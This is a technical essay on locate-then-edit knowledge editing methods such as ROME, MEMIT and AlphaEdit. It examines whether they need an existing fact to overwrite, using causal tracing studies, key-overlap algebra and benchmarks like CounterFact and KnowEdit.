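A step in an editing method can depend on an existing fact in three ways. The dependence is logical if the step makes no sense without the fact, practical if the step still runs but gives worse results, and only a habit of evaluation if the scoring uses the old fact but the edit doesn't. The table classifies the steps of a single ROME edit this way. MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ from ROME mainly in how they change the weights.

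| Step | Does it use the old object? | What it takes for granted | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the layer | Yes, but for other facts | The model knows some facts | Logical for tracing, none for the edit |
| Computing the key | No | The model forms a distinctive vector for the subject | Practical |
| Searching for the value | No | Later layers can read the relation and produce the new object | Practical |
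| Preserving "Space Needle is a" | No | The model already describes the subject sensibly | Practical, and optional |
| Changing the weights | No | The key is not zero | None |
| Scoring on CounterFact | Yes | There is an old object to compare with | Habit of evaluation |

### Choosing the layer

Causal tracing measures how far the probability of the right answer recovers after noise has lowered it. If a model has no answer for (Harrow Spire, city, ?), "Seattle" might have a probability of 1% before the noise and 1% after it, which leaves nothing to recover. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, write the tracing effect as a share of the lost probability:

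(P*(h) − P*) / (P − P*)

If P and P* are equal, this is a division by zero. An experimenter could instead trace whatever answer the model gives, such as "London", but this would only show where a guess comes from.

Meng and colleagues traced only statements that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. They had the model continue prompts built from CounterFact facts, kept the texts in which it generated the correct object before any other capitalized word, and took all 1,000 traced statements from this set.

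None of this prevents an insertion, because ROME's users choose the layer once per model rather than once per fact. This is still common. *Moir* (2026) selects one block of neighbouring layers for each of six models by tracing 100 CounterFact prompts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B for every edit, after comparing eight candidate blocks on 1,000 CounterFact records. An insertion therefore goes into layers chosen using other facts.

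The choice could still favour modification if each fact had its own place in the model and editing worked best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J. They took 652 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly, so that there was something to locate. For each fact, they traced MLP outputs in windows of five layers and then tried the same ROME edit at nine different layers, one at a time. They scored each edit as

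rewrite score = (P′(o*) − P(o*)) / (1 − P(o*))

where P(o*) is the probability of the new object before the edit and P′(o*) its probability afterwards. A score of 1 means that the model became certain of the new object.

At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects had slightly lower rewrite scores (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%.

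The 94.7% is less impressive than it sounds. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at the last layer. Generalization is a fairer test because it varied more. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in generalization, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and on four other editing problems. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the explained variance in rewrite scores. It added at most 0.3 points for erasing a fact, where one would most expect the fact's location to matter.

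They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it did point to the last token of the subject's name.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more mechanical explanation. Suppose an early layer writes some information into the hidden state and a much later layer reads it. Any MLP block in between adds its output to the same hidden state, and the block's output matrix can normally produce the vector that the later layer responds to. A rank-one edit can make the block add this vector whenever the subject appears, even if the block played no part in recalling the fact. In a separate task about names in a sentence, changing a single direction inside an MLP block could shift the model's answer even after the block's weights were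 replaced with random numbers. If this explanation is right, an edit can work even when the edited layer doesn't contain an old fact.

Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the fact about where the Space Needle is in layer 18 with one prompt wording and in layer 14 with another. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which the best edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

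*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is a partial exception. It studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success were closely correlated across layers (0.98), but in another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. These figures compare layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing may therefore be a reasonable way to choose one layer for a whole model, which is how ROME uses it, even if it doesn't show where to edit a particular fact.

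Some newer ways of choosing layers use the old answer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) replaces tracing with gradients, which it computes for both the old and the new knowledge. An insertion has no old knowledge, so this method would work only if the user chose the layers beforehand using other facts.

### Searching for the value

The loss that ROME minimizes contains the new object but not the old one. The search raises the probability of "Paris", and because probabilities add up to one, the probability of "Seattle" has to fall as "Paris" approaches certainty. However, ROME leaves the later layers unchanged, so the search only works if they can already turn a vector at "Needle" into a word at the end of the prompt.

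Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, investigated how they do it in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with about 1,200 queries for each model. They call the process attribute extraction, and describe three stages:

1. **Enrichment.** MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues converted this hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary and looked at the top 50. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88%.
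2. **Passing on the relation.** The last token of the prompt takes in information from words such as "is in the city of". Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%.
3. **Extraction.** In higher layers, attention at the last token reads the subject representation and picks out the attribute that fits the relation. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60%.

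In 68.2% of the queries to GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block. The same was true of at least one MLP block in 31.3% of queries. In the subject representation, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting an attribute rather than just copying the most prominent one.

Some of this machinery is specific to particular subjects. In about 30% of extraction cases in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, one of the parallel heads in an attention block had the link between subject and attribute in its own weights. The weights contain no such link for an unknown subject.

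Other parts seem to serve many subjects. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximated the step from subject to object with one linear function for each relation. For almost half of the relations, this function matched the model's answer more than 60% of the time. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted linear functions on some subjects and tested them on others. On a scale where 1 means that the right attribute always ranked first, the functions scored 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. The test subjects were real, so the models may well have known them, but the result still suggests that a model can read a relation from a subject without a separate mechanism for that subject.

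This is encouraging for the Harrow Spire. If a model can read a city from its representations of many towers, the edit may only need to supply a vector that resembles those of towers in Seattle. Giving the Space Needle a resident poet could be harder, even though the tower is famous, because the model may rarely have seen that relation with a building. Replacing one resident poet with another could be hard for the same reason, so the relevant condition is that the model is familiar with the relation, not that it already has an answer.

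Geva and colleagues studied only queries that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show how the later layers treat unfamiliar subjects. Hase and colleagues came closer to testing this in one variant, where they added noise to the subject's tokens, as in causal tracing, and edited GPT-J to give the true answer despite the noise. ROME's search took longer to converge, so they allowed it 25 steps instead of 20. This is weak evidence that the dependence on an existing fact is practical rather than logical.

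Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked at what the later layers do after an edit. In one example, they used ROME to make a GPT-2 model answer "Intel". Before the edit, an attention head in layer 15 produced "controller" from the prompt. Afterwards, the same head extracted "Intel" from the subject's position. The edit had supplied new information to an existing mechanism. The researchers suggest that edits may add such signals without altering what the model has stored.

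The search can also find a vector that makes the model produce the new object whichever relation a question is about. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested edits such as making Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft by asking other questions about the same subject, such as when Microsoft was founded. On these questions, ROME edits to GPT-J raised the new object's average probability from 0.63% to 54.15% and lowered the right answer's from 6.95% to 1.80%. MEMIT edits raised the new object's average probability to 33.45%.

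*Relation Also Knows* (2024) connects this problem to the choice of token. Editing at the subject's last token disturbs the subject's other relations, while editing at the relation's last token avoids this but affects other subjects more. For insertion, the shortcut means an edit could succeed even if the later layers barely used the relation. The model would answer the test prompt correctly but also give "Seattle" as the Harrow Spire's architect.

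### Preserving the description of the subject

The second term of ROME's loss penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a". For a known subject, this protects real knowledge. The term can also be computed for an unknown subject, as in "Harrow Spire is a", because a model always predicts something, but its predictions may be guesses from the name. If the model predicts "church", the term helps preserve a mistake. And if the fact to insert is that the Harrow Spire is a skyscraper, the two terms conflict, because the first rewards predicting "skyscraper" while the second penalizes any change on almost the same prompt.

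This term presupposes a known subject but not a known fact. For example, it is as useful for inserting a resident poet at the Space Needle as it is for modifying an existing fact. The user can also easily weaken the term by lowering its weight λ. Hase and colleagues tried 0.0625, 0.9 and 1.

The evaluation can also depend on this assumption. Hase and colleagues compute an "essence score" by sampling five continuations of "{subject} is a" from the unedited model and checking whether they become less likely after the edit. For a new entity, a high score could mean that the model still describes it wrongly.

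### Scoring against an old object

CounterFact's scores for edit success and specificity both compare the new object with the old one. For the Harrow Spire's city, there is no old object, so neither comparison is possible, and there is no way to choose neighbouring subjects that share the old object.

This is a feature of the benchmark that other tests don't share. The rewrite score uses only the new object. Meng and colleagues also tested ROME on zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, where an edit succeeds if the new object becomes the model's top answer. GPT-2 XL gave this answer in 22.2% of cases before editing and 99.8% after. The remaining 77.8% probably included both wrong and missing answers, which the score doesn't distinguish.

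CounterFact edits also replace a correct answer less often than the dataset's notation implies. When Hase and colleagues had GPT-J generate up to 36 tokens for each prompt in about a tenth of the dataset, it named the recorded true object in only 32.6% of cases. Yet when Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact records, edit success was 99.9%, and the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 99.4 percentage points. Unless those records were very unusual, most of the successful edits did not replace a correct answer.

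These cases are not clean insertions, because GPT-J may have stored a different answer, or stored the right one without producing it. Still, the cases make it very unlikely that ROME needs the model to have stored the particular old object in the request.

### Changing the weights

The weight change is the clearest reason to doubt that these methods need an old fact. ROME starts from the gap v* − Wk*, where Wk* is the layer's current output for the subject's key, k*. A matrix gives an output for every vector, whether or not that output counts as a memory. Wk* also includes whatever else the layer contributes about the Space Needle, so it is not simply the layer's vector for "Seattle". ROME can compute the update as long as C has an inverse and k* is not zero.

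Meng and colleagues' wording fits this. They call the step "inserting the fact" and write that "we can insert any fact directly once" the key and value are known. Elsewhere, they write of inserting a new triple in place of the current one, but this describes their test cases and adds nothing to the formula.

In the algebra, an old fact is more of an obstacle than a requirement. ROME's objective favors preserving all the layer's existing key-value pairs, including any old pair for the Space Needle, and only the strict condition Ŵk* = v* overrides this. AlphaEdit's equations allow no change in the layer's output for any key in K₀, so an edit would be impossible if K₀ contained exactly the key being edited. A key with a component outside the span of the keys in K₀ could still be edited. In practice, AlphaEdit changes known facts with high success, presumably because the protection is only approximate.

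The formula does give every edit a cost. The squared error that ROME's update adds on existing keys is

‖v* − Wk*‖² / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

In the made-up layer with W = (1, 1), where C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, changing the output for the key (1, 1) from 2 to 4 gave a penalty of 2² / 1.25 = 3.2. For a much shorter key, (0.2, −0.1), the layer returns 0.1. Raising this output to 4 gives a penalty of 3.9² / 0.02 = 760.5 and changes the weights to (10.75, −18.5). The edit produces the specified output, but it would badly disrupt the layer's output for most other keys.

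The formula therefore works the same way whether or not the layer held an old fact, but the key strongly affects how much an edit disturbs the layer's other outputs. The disturbance is large if the key is short or points mainly in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Whether unfamiliar names produce such keys is an empirical question.

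## What does a model hold for a name it has never seen?

A model produces a vector for any string of text, so an edit always has a key, even for the Harrow Spire, which no training text mentions. But the key also has to be nearly the same wherever the name appears and differ from the keys of other names. There is good evidence about the representations models build for unseen names, but hardly any about their keys.

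### From tokens to a subject representation

The model receives an unfamiliar name as several familiar pieces, perhaps "Har", "row", "Sp" and "ire". Each piece starts as a vector, called its embedding, that is the same in every text. Early attention blocks carry information from the first pieces to the last one, and early MLP blocks add whatever training has linked to the combination. Geva and colleagues describe this as the enrichment stage.

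*From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests that models combine a word's tokens very early. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attended more to the tokens just before it than a single-token word did, and in later layers it attended less.

Most of the information about a subject comes from enrichment. In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens are related to the subject. For the plain average of a name's embeddings, the share is only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. It rises to 19.3% and 28.6% for the best single piece of a name, presumably because some pieces are informative by themselves.

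Switching off early attention blocks lowered this share by less than 30%, far less than switching off early MLP blocks did. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention blocks the subject's vectors from early layers, before enrichment had finished, those blocks extracted the answer up to 50% less often. A name that gets no enrichment should therefore give the later layers much less information to extract.

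Enrichment can be inaccurate even for famous people. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The representation seems to mix facts about the subject with facts about similar subjects.

Models differ in which early blocks matter most for recalling facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), these are the MLP blocks in GPT models and LLaMA 3.1-8B, but the attention blocks in LLaMA 3.2-3B and most Qwen models. Locate-then-edit methods change only MLP weights, but they may still work in the latter models, because an edited MLP block can supply a fact even if it didn't help recall that fact before the edit.

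### What is different about rare and invented names

*From Tokens to Words* also compared real words with invented ones, such as random but pronounceable strings. The hidden states of the two groups diverged in the middle layers, and a simple nearest-neighbour classifier could tell them apart with 89% accuracy. The paper describes this as an inner lexicon of words that the model recognises. The lexicon has gaps, though. For 23% of real multi-token words, the researchers could never recover the word from its last token's hidden states.

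Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on names. They took the hidden state at the last token of a name and fed it back to the model, along with a vector trained to act as an instruction to write the name out. The model received no other input, so it could succeed only if the hidden state contained enough information to reconstruct the whole name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. For random three-token sequences, the success rate was 9%.

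Morand and colleagues could recover the full name from the last token's state for common names, but often couldn't for less common ones. How often a name appeared in a large training corpus mattered more than how many tokens it had. When they also supplied the surrounding text, accuracy rose to 93%, because the model could find the name and copy it. So a model seems to handle a rare name partly by attending back to it in the text, without storing all of it in one vector.

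This could be a problem for ROME, whose key comes from the last token alone. If the state at "ire" retains little of "Harrow", the key may resemble that of any other name ending in "Spire". The experiment doesn't prove this, since two vectors can differ clearly even if a model can't turn either back into text.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model distinguishes entities by checking whether its hidden states for different mentions of one entity form a cluster separate from those of other entities. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, five models scored 0.8–0.9 on names that can refer to several entities, and 0.66–0.8 on entities that go by several names. In Llama-2 7B, for example, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer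 8. However, Sakata and colleagues left out entities with fewer than five mentions, which probably removed many of the rare names that matter here.

Weak enrichment also leads to wrong answers. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) measured how strongly the MLP outputs at the subject's last token favoured the true answer. In some errors, the early layers had added much less information about the answer than they do when the model is right. In others, the information was present but the later attention blocks failed to select it. An unseen name should produce the first kind of error, because the weights contain nothing specific to add. A locate-then-edit method supplies the missing information by putting a suitable vector directly into the MLP output.

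### Features for known and unknown entities

Models also represent whether they recognise a name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for this signal in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state down into a few active components out of many thousands. Each component, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the hidden state. For every feature, they computed

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

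and the reverse for features of known entities. They then chose the features that scored well on all four types of entity: players, films, cities and songs. The best ones were in the middle layers. In the two-billion-parameter model, the unknown-entity feature responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features activated more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. This is the closest available test to the Harrow Spire case, although some of the titles may have appeared in the training text in other contexts.

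To see what the features do, they added the corresponding directions to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the end of the user's instruction. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the known-entity direction made it refuse slightly less often than normal, and in one example it made up an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were large, about twice as long as the hidden state.

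Anthropic found what seems to be a related mechanism in Claude, in which a familiar name turns off the default refusal to answer. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, Claude named a sport for Michael Batkin, a person it had no information about. There is also some evidence of a similar signal in single neurons. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that neurons identified from wrong answers to simple questions also predict when a model will make things up about entities that don't exist.

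The most important result for editing is that, in Gemma 2, the attention heads that extract attributes attended less to the last token of an unknown name than to that of a known one. Adding the unknown-entity direction at that token reduced attention to known names as well, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. A ROME edit introduces the new fact at this same token, so if later heads attend little to it, the fact may not reach the answer.

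ROME's search for a value might avoid this problem, because it can return any vector that makes the model produce the new object. That vector could both carry the fact and cancel the unknown-entity signal. No one seems to have tested whether it does.

### How much of an edit reaches another key

ROME's rank-one update makes the layer return v* for the edited key k*, but the same changed matrix then processes every other key. For another key k, the new output is

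Ŵk = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk

Substituting Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) gives

Ŵk − Wk = s · (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

So the output for k changes by the intended edit multiplied by a single number s, the share of the edit that spills over to k. For the edited key itself, s is 1. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derive the same number and show that the spillover from successive edits adds up on each old key.

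For a good key, the share should be close to 1 when k comes from the same name in a different sentence, because otherwise the edit may not show up there, and close to 0 when k belongs to a different subject.

The following keys have two components, where real ones have thousands. They are an illustration and don't come from any model.

| Edited key k* | Other key k | C | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
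| (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | Identity matrix | 0.80 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) | 4 and 1 on the diagonal | 0.38 |
| (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.995) | Identity matrix | 0.10 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | (1, 0) | 4 and 1 on the diagonal | 2.50 |

In the first row, C has no effect. The numerator is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 and the denominator is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the neighbour receives 80% of the edit.

In the second row, ordinary text uses the first component more heavily, so C⁻¹k* is (0.2, 0.6). The numerator is 0.2 and the denominator is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, which gives about 0.38. The update has moved towards the second component, where this neighbour is zero. In the third row, the keys are nearly perpendicular, so only a tenth of the edit spills over.

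The last row uses the short key from the earlier example of a disruptive edit. Its neighbour changes two and a half times as much as the edited subject. Shares can also be negative, which means the neighbour's output moves in the opposite direction.

The same overlap determines what the layer returns for a new name before any edit. If W is the best least-squares fit to its stored pairs, then W = VKᵀC⁻¹, and therefore

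Wk* = Σᵢ (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k*) vᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the stored keys and values. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, use this result to describe retrieval as a weighted sum of existing memories. The layer's output for the Harrow Spire is a mixture of what it returns for other keys, and the keys with the most overlap count the most.

The weight on each stored value, kᵢᵀC⁻¹k*, is also the numerator of the share of an edit to the new name that reaches key kᵢ. So if the model guesses "London" because the Harrow Spire's key overlaps with those of places in London, an edit that puts the tower in Seattle will also push those places towards Seattle. This is only an approximation, because real weights are not an exact least-squares fit, but it shows why a plausible guess about a new name can be a bad sign for specificity.

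### Are keys stable across contexts?

*The Fall of ROME: Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* describes the most extreme case of an unstable key. It compares ROME edits that wrecked a model with 1,000 normal edits. ROME's original code mixed up k̄, the key averaged over random prefixes, with kᵘ, the key from the name with no prefix, so the denominator of the update was k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ.

In GPT-2 XL, the size of this denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for the edits that caused a collapse. In GPT-J, the figures were 12.78 and 0.04. The numerators differed by only about a factor of two. GPT-2 XL's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,085. When k̄ was used throughout, it stayed below 71.

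A tiny k̄ᵀC⁻¹kᵘ also means that the two keys for the same name barely overlap. With the corrected formula, an edit to k̄ has almost no effect on the output for kᵘ. This explains why the correction prevented collapse without making these edits work. Their success rate was 5.2% in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised it to 100% in both models, but the edits still succeeded on reworded prompts only 17% and 33% of the time, respectively.

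The problem comes from the name's position at the start of the prompt and has little to do with how familiar the name is, since the first tokens of normal prompts produced similarly unusual vectors. A new name usually has several tokens, so its last token has some text before it, which makes the Harrow Spire a safer subject here than a one-token name such as France. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama 3 mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers add a special token before the text.

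Keys for ordinary subjects are also unstable, though less so. Yan and colleagues took 100 CounterFact facts, changed the context or the subject's wording, and measured how much the new key in LLaMA-2 overlapped with the original, which scores 1. After 512 tokens of unrelated text, the score was between 0.2 and 0.9. When they rephrased the subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", it generally fell below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key.

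In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, ROME edits to facts the model already had succeeded 100% of the time on the original prompts, 89.8% after long unrelated text and 61.0% with rephrased subjects. The edits worked for most rephrased subjects even though the keys had generally overlapped by less than 0.4. This may be because ROME's search raises the new object's probability so high that an edit can lose some of its effect and still succeed.

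It is hard to predict whether new names would do better or worse. Their last token may depend more on the surrounding text, because the model has no stored information to add about the name. But new names are less likely to have several established variants.

### Are keys distinct from each other?

Hu and colleagues computed the share for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects, in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most shares were close to zero, but a few were large. Larger models generally had less overlap, and later layers had more than earlier ones.

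The most extreme overlaps Hu and colleagues describe are in the first layer, where "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky" had a share above 0.95 in four models, and "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a share of 1.00 in GPT-J. They attribute this to related meanings. For GPT-J, there is a simpler explanation. Its MLP and attention blocks read the same input within each layer, so the first MLP block processes each token before attention has added anything from the others. Both software names end in "1", and the two surnames probably end in the same token. Each pair would then have identical keys, whatever the names meant. ROME and MEMIT edit later layers, where the rest of the name can affect the key.

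*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured plain cosine similarity, which equals the share if C is the identity matrix and both keys have the same length. The similarity averaged close to zero over 200 pairs of different subjects in layers 15 and 17 of Qwen2.5-14B. In a smaller Qwen model, it reached about 0.5 for nearly identical names, such as different versions of the iPhone. In one resulting failure the paper describes, a model edited with MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, attributed the iPhone 11 to Tesla.

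Even when the average is near zero, a few neighbours can be close, and an edit needs only one to cause visible damage. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys most similar to those of CounterFact subjects. The closest match for Michael Jordan was "Kobe" in a passage about basketball, and the closest match for the BMW Z3 was a Toyota Celica. They did not divide the similarity scores by the subject's overlap with itself, so the scores don't show what share of an edit these neighbours would receive.

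Random prefixes may help a little. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* argues that averaging over them moves very similar keys further apart and makes each key more robust to rewording.

No published study appears to have measured key overlap for names that a model has never seen. Existing measurements mostly cover established people, places and products. Keys for new names could overlap more, because they might consist largely of the last token plus a general signal that the name is unfamiliar. In that case, an edit to the Harrow Spire could also affect every other new tower called a spire. But differences in the names' tokens may be enough to keep their keys distinct, as they seem to be for most familiar names.

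One could measure this fairly simply by taking names that first appeared after a model's training data ended, such as Ferrando and colleagues' songs, and computing their keys at the layer ROME edits. Comparing the shares among these names with those among familiar songs would show whether new names crowd together. The value of k*ᵀC⁻¹k* would show whether their keys are unusually hard to edit. Without such data, explanations that attribute failed edits to the key are guesses. For instance, *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) suggests that ROME may have difficulty finding the right parameters when neither the key nor the value is a well-known entity, but it infers this from the text edited models generate.

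## Do experiments show insertion failing where modification succeeds?

The cleanest test would use the same editor on pairs of facts that share a relation, have equally long answers, and differ only in whether the model already had an answer. The best-known studies compare whole datasets, which differ in much more than whether the edit inserts or modifies a fact. If ROME scores worse on a set of new facts than on a set of old ones, the new facts may be harder to teach by any method. Fine-tuning is a useful check because it doesn't involve locating a stored fact. If fine-tuning also does worse on the new facts, ROME's lower score is only weak evidence that ROME needs something to overwrite.

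### New entities in GPT-2 XL

In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, Yasumasa Onoe and colleagues argue that ROME should struggle with new entities because it works by finding and editing existing information about an entity. To test ROME and several other editors, they gave each model a one-sentence definition of an entity, then checked whether it could complete other sentences about that entity.

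The easier dataset, Entity Inferences, has 170 test sentences about 85 entities. These are television series and natural disasters from 2020 and 2021, along with invented people such as the film director Leighanna Smith. Each sentence has 6 to 12 possible completions, and the model is right if it gives the correct one the highest probability. Some sentences can be completed with information from the definition, such as a series' genre, while others need a little common sense, such as knowing that people watch a series.

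The table has the results for GPT-2 XL. Specificity here is accuracy on sentences about similar entities, which should stay at 32.9%.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No edit | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| ROME | 54.3 | 29.9 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole model | 62.9 | 24.1 |
| Definition in the prompt | 64.1 | 32.9 |

The paper gives ROME's gain as 23.5 points, but the difference between 54.3 and 32.9 is 21.4. Whichever figure is wrong, ROME achieved at least 70% of the large gain from fine-tuning the whole model, and did less damage to similar entities.

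Many of the edits behind this apparent success for insertion may not have tested unknown names. The researchers gave ROME a single word as the subject. For Hurricane Nana, the subject was "Hurricane", and "Nana" became part of the relation. ROME therefore took its key from "Hurricane", before the model had processed the rest of the name, and the edit changed what GPT-2 XL associates with an already familiar word. Likewise, the subject for the Korean series *Tale of the Nine Tailed* was "Tale". Some full names weren't new either. One entity is a 2020 television serial called *Dracula*, and the test sentence is about how Dracula makes the speaker feel. GPT-2 XL could plausibly choose "scared" even if its training data never mentioned the serial.

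The harder dataset, ECBD, contains 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia about 208 entities that originated between January 2020 and September 2021. The model has to predict a missing phrase and is scored by perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-2 XL's perplexity was 42.8 before any edit and 26.6 with the entity's definition in the prompt, but it rose above 100 with ROME.

That is a bad failure, but Onoe and colleagues left it out of their main results because they consider ECBD out of scope for ROME. Its definitions don't divide naturally into a subject, a relation and an object. When they forced the definition of the 2020 UEFA Super Cup into this format, the subject was "UEFA" and the object was "was the", so the edit doesn't teach the model anything about the football match.

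ECBD is also hard for other editors. The definition contains the missing phrase in only 29 of the 1,000 cases, so the model usually has to infer something the definition doesn't state. Fine-tuning all of GPT-2 XL lowered perplexity only from 42.8 to 39.4. On GPT-Neo, the meta-learning editor MEND raised it from 38.8 to 48.6.

The best evidence against ROME comes from a subset of 152 easier examples in which the definition always contains the missing phrase. Fine-tuning lowered perplexity on these from 31.0 to 16.8, while ROME's was again over 100. So ROME failed on new entities where fine-tuning worked, but the awkward format could account for this, since fine-tuning trained on the whole definition and ROME had to pick out a single object.

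Three examples of generated text separate the subject from the object more clearly:

| Subject | New employer | What the edited model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs | State Powers, an unfamiliar company | Jobs was known for the electric car and ideas about energy |
| Lawrence Palmer, an unfamiliar person | Apple | Palmer was famous for designing Apple's Macintosh computers |
| Lawrence Palmer | State Powers | Palmer was famous for a role in a television series |

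The second edit inserted a fact about an unfamiliar subject, and it worked. Only the edit with both an unfamiliar subject and an unfamiliar object failed. The researchers asked what Palmer was famous for, not which company Palmer ran, so the model may have learned the company's name but had no other information about it. One example of each kind can't establish a rule, but the second edit shows that ROME can sometimes add a fact about an unfamiliar person.

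### Three operations in one benchmark

KnowEdit, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is the most convenient place to compare insertion, modification and deletion because it has a separate test set for each. The table shows results for Llama2-7b-chat, an open model with seven billion parameters. SERAC leaves the original model unchanged and sends relevant questions to a second, smaller model. For in-context editing, the researchers put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that".

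| Operation and measure (%) | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | In-context editing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Insertion**, recent facts: edit success | 97.2 | 97.1 | 98.7 | 60.7 |
| Portability | 55.3 | 56.4 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| Specificity | 54.8 | 52.2 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| **Modification**, false facts: edit success | 98.6 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 69.8 |
| Portability | 55.9 | 58.6 | 76.1 | 45.3 |
| Specificity | 52.0 | 46.6 | 99.0 | 32.4 |
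| **Modification**, question answering: edit success | 96.8 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 66.0 |
| Portability | 52.6 | 52.7 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| Specificity | 53.7 | 48.3 | 30.2 | 23.1 |
| **Deletion**, private information: edit success | 85.0 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 72.5 |
| Specificity | 50.3 | 67.5 | 100.0 | 56.6 |

ROME and MEMIT do about as well on insertion as on modification. ROME's edit success and portability on insertion both fall between its scores on the two modification sets. If the lack of an old fact were a serious problem for these editors, their insertion scores should have been lower.

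In-context editing does worse on insertion than on either modification set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its low scores come from a conflict between the prompt and what the model already knows. But a new fact should cause less conflict than a changed one, so insertion should be the easiest case if they are right. Either the explanation is wrong or the insertion set contains many facts that aren't new.

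Performance clearly drops only for deletion, especially with MEMIT. A missing old fact can't be the reason, since deletion starts with an existing fact. The set has only 80 test cases. The paper's discussion gives ROME deletion scores of 90% for edit success and 55.6% for specificity, slightly higher than those in its table. The table is probably more reliable, since the researchers updated it after fixing errors in their software.

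### How new are the "new" facts?

KnowEdit takes its insertion set from the recent facts that Cohen and colleagues collected for RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. These facts come from recent changes to Wikidata, which don't always record recent events. For example, a volunteer can add the name of a medieval duke's father at any time.

The subjects aren't especially new either. The subjects of recent facts in RippleEdits average 31.7 facts in Wikidata and 278 links from other Wikipedia pages. Subjects that Cohen and colleagues sampled from all of Wikidata average 13.3 facts and 122 links. So the insertion set mostly resembles the example of the Space Needle's resident poet, where the subject already existed. The new entities in WikiFactDiff are closer to the Harrow Spire.

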